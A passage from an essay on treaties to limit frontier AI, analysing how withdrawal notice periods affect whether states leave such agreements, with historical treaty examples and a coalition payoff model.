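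Members of some treaties have instead faced complete collapse of the agreement if any one of them left. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, if one member gave notice, the treaty ended for all members two years later. Japan gave notice in 1934 anyway. Like the former Soviet Union in Eyckmans's model of the Kyoto Protocol, it preferred no agreement to the existing one.

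Proposals differ on how much notice a member should give before withdrawing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. This is meant to let members escape the limits before an outsider with newly acquired chips can overtake them. Scher and colleagues want 12 months so that the other members can make sure the departing state can't build dangerous systems.

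A long notice period does not by itself speed up the reactions that deter an exit. Suppose each other member needs six months to decide whether to follow. If everyone must give the same notice, their exits still come six months apart, whether the notice lasts four months or 12. In the coalition of eight, with a 30 per cent yearly chance of AGI, the first leaver would get 34.5 on average, more than the 34 it gets by staying.

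The result changes if one state's notice lets the others leave without giving their own as soon as its exit takes effect. With four months' notice, the second state leaves two months after the first and the third leaves six months later. The first leaver expects only 32.3, so it stays. With 12 months' notice, both of the others can leave on the same day as the first, so the first leaver gets 29.5 immediately.

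A project could therefore set a long notice period for a state that leaves alone and a short one for a joint decision to lift the limits when an outsider is catching up. Its rules would also have to cover states that stop complying without formally leaving. In 2023, for example, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, instead of withdrawing. If the project's treaty treated a suspension as notice of withdrawal, the other members could begin to respond at once.
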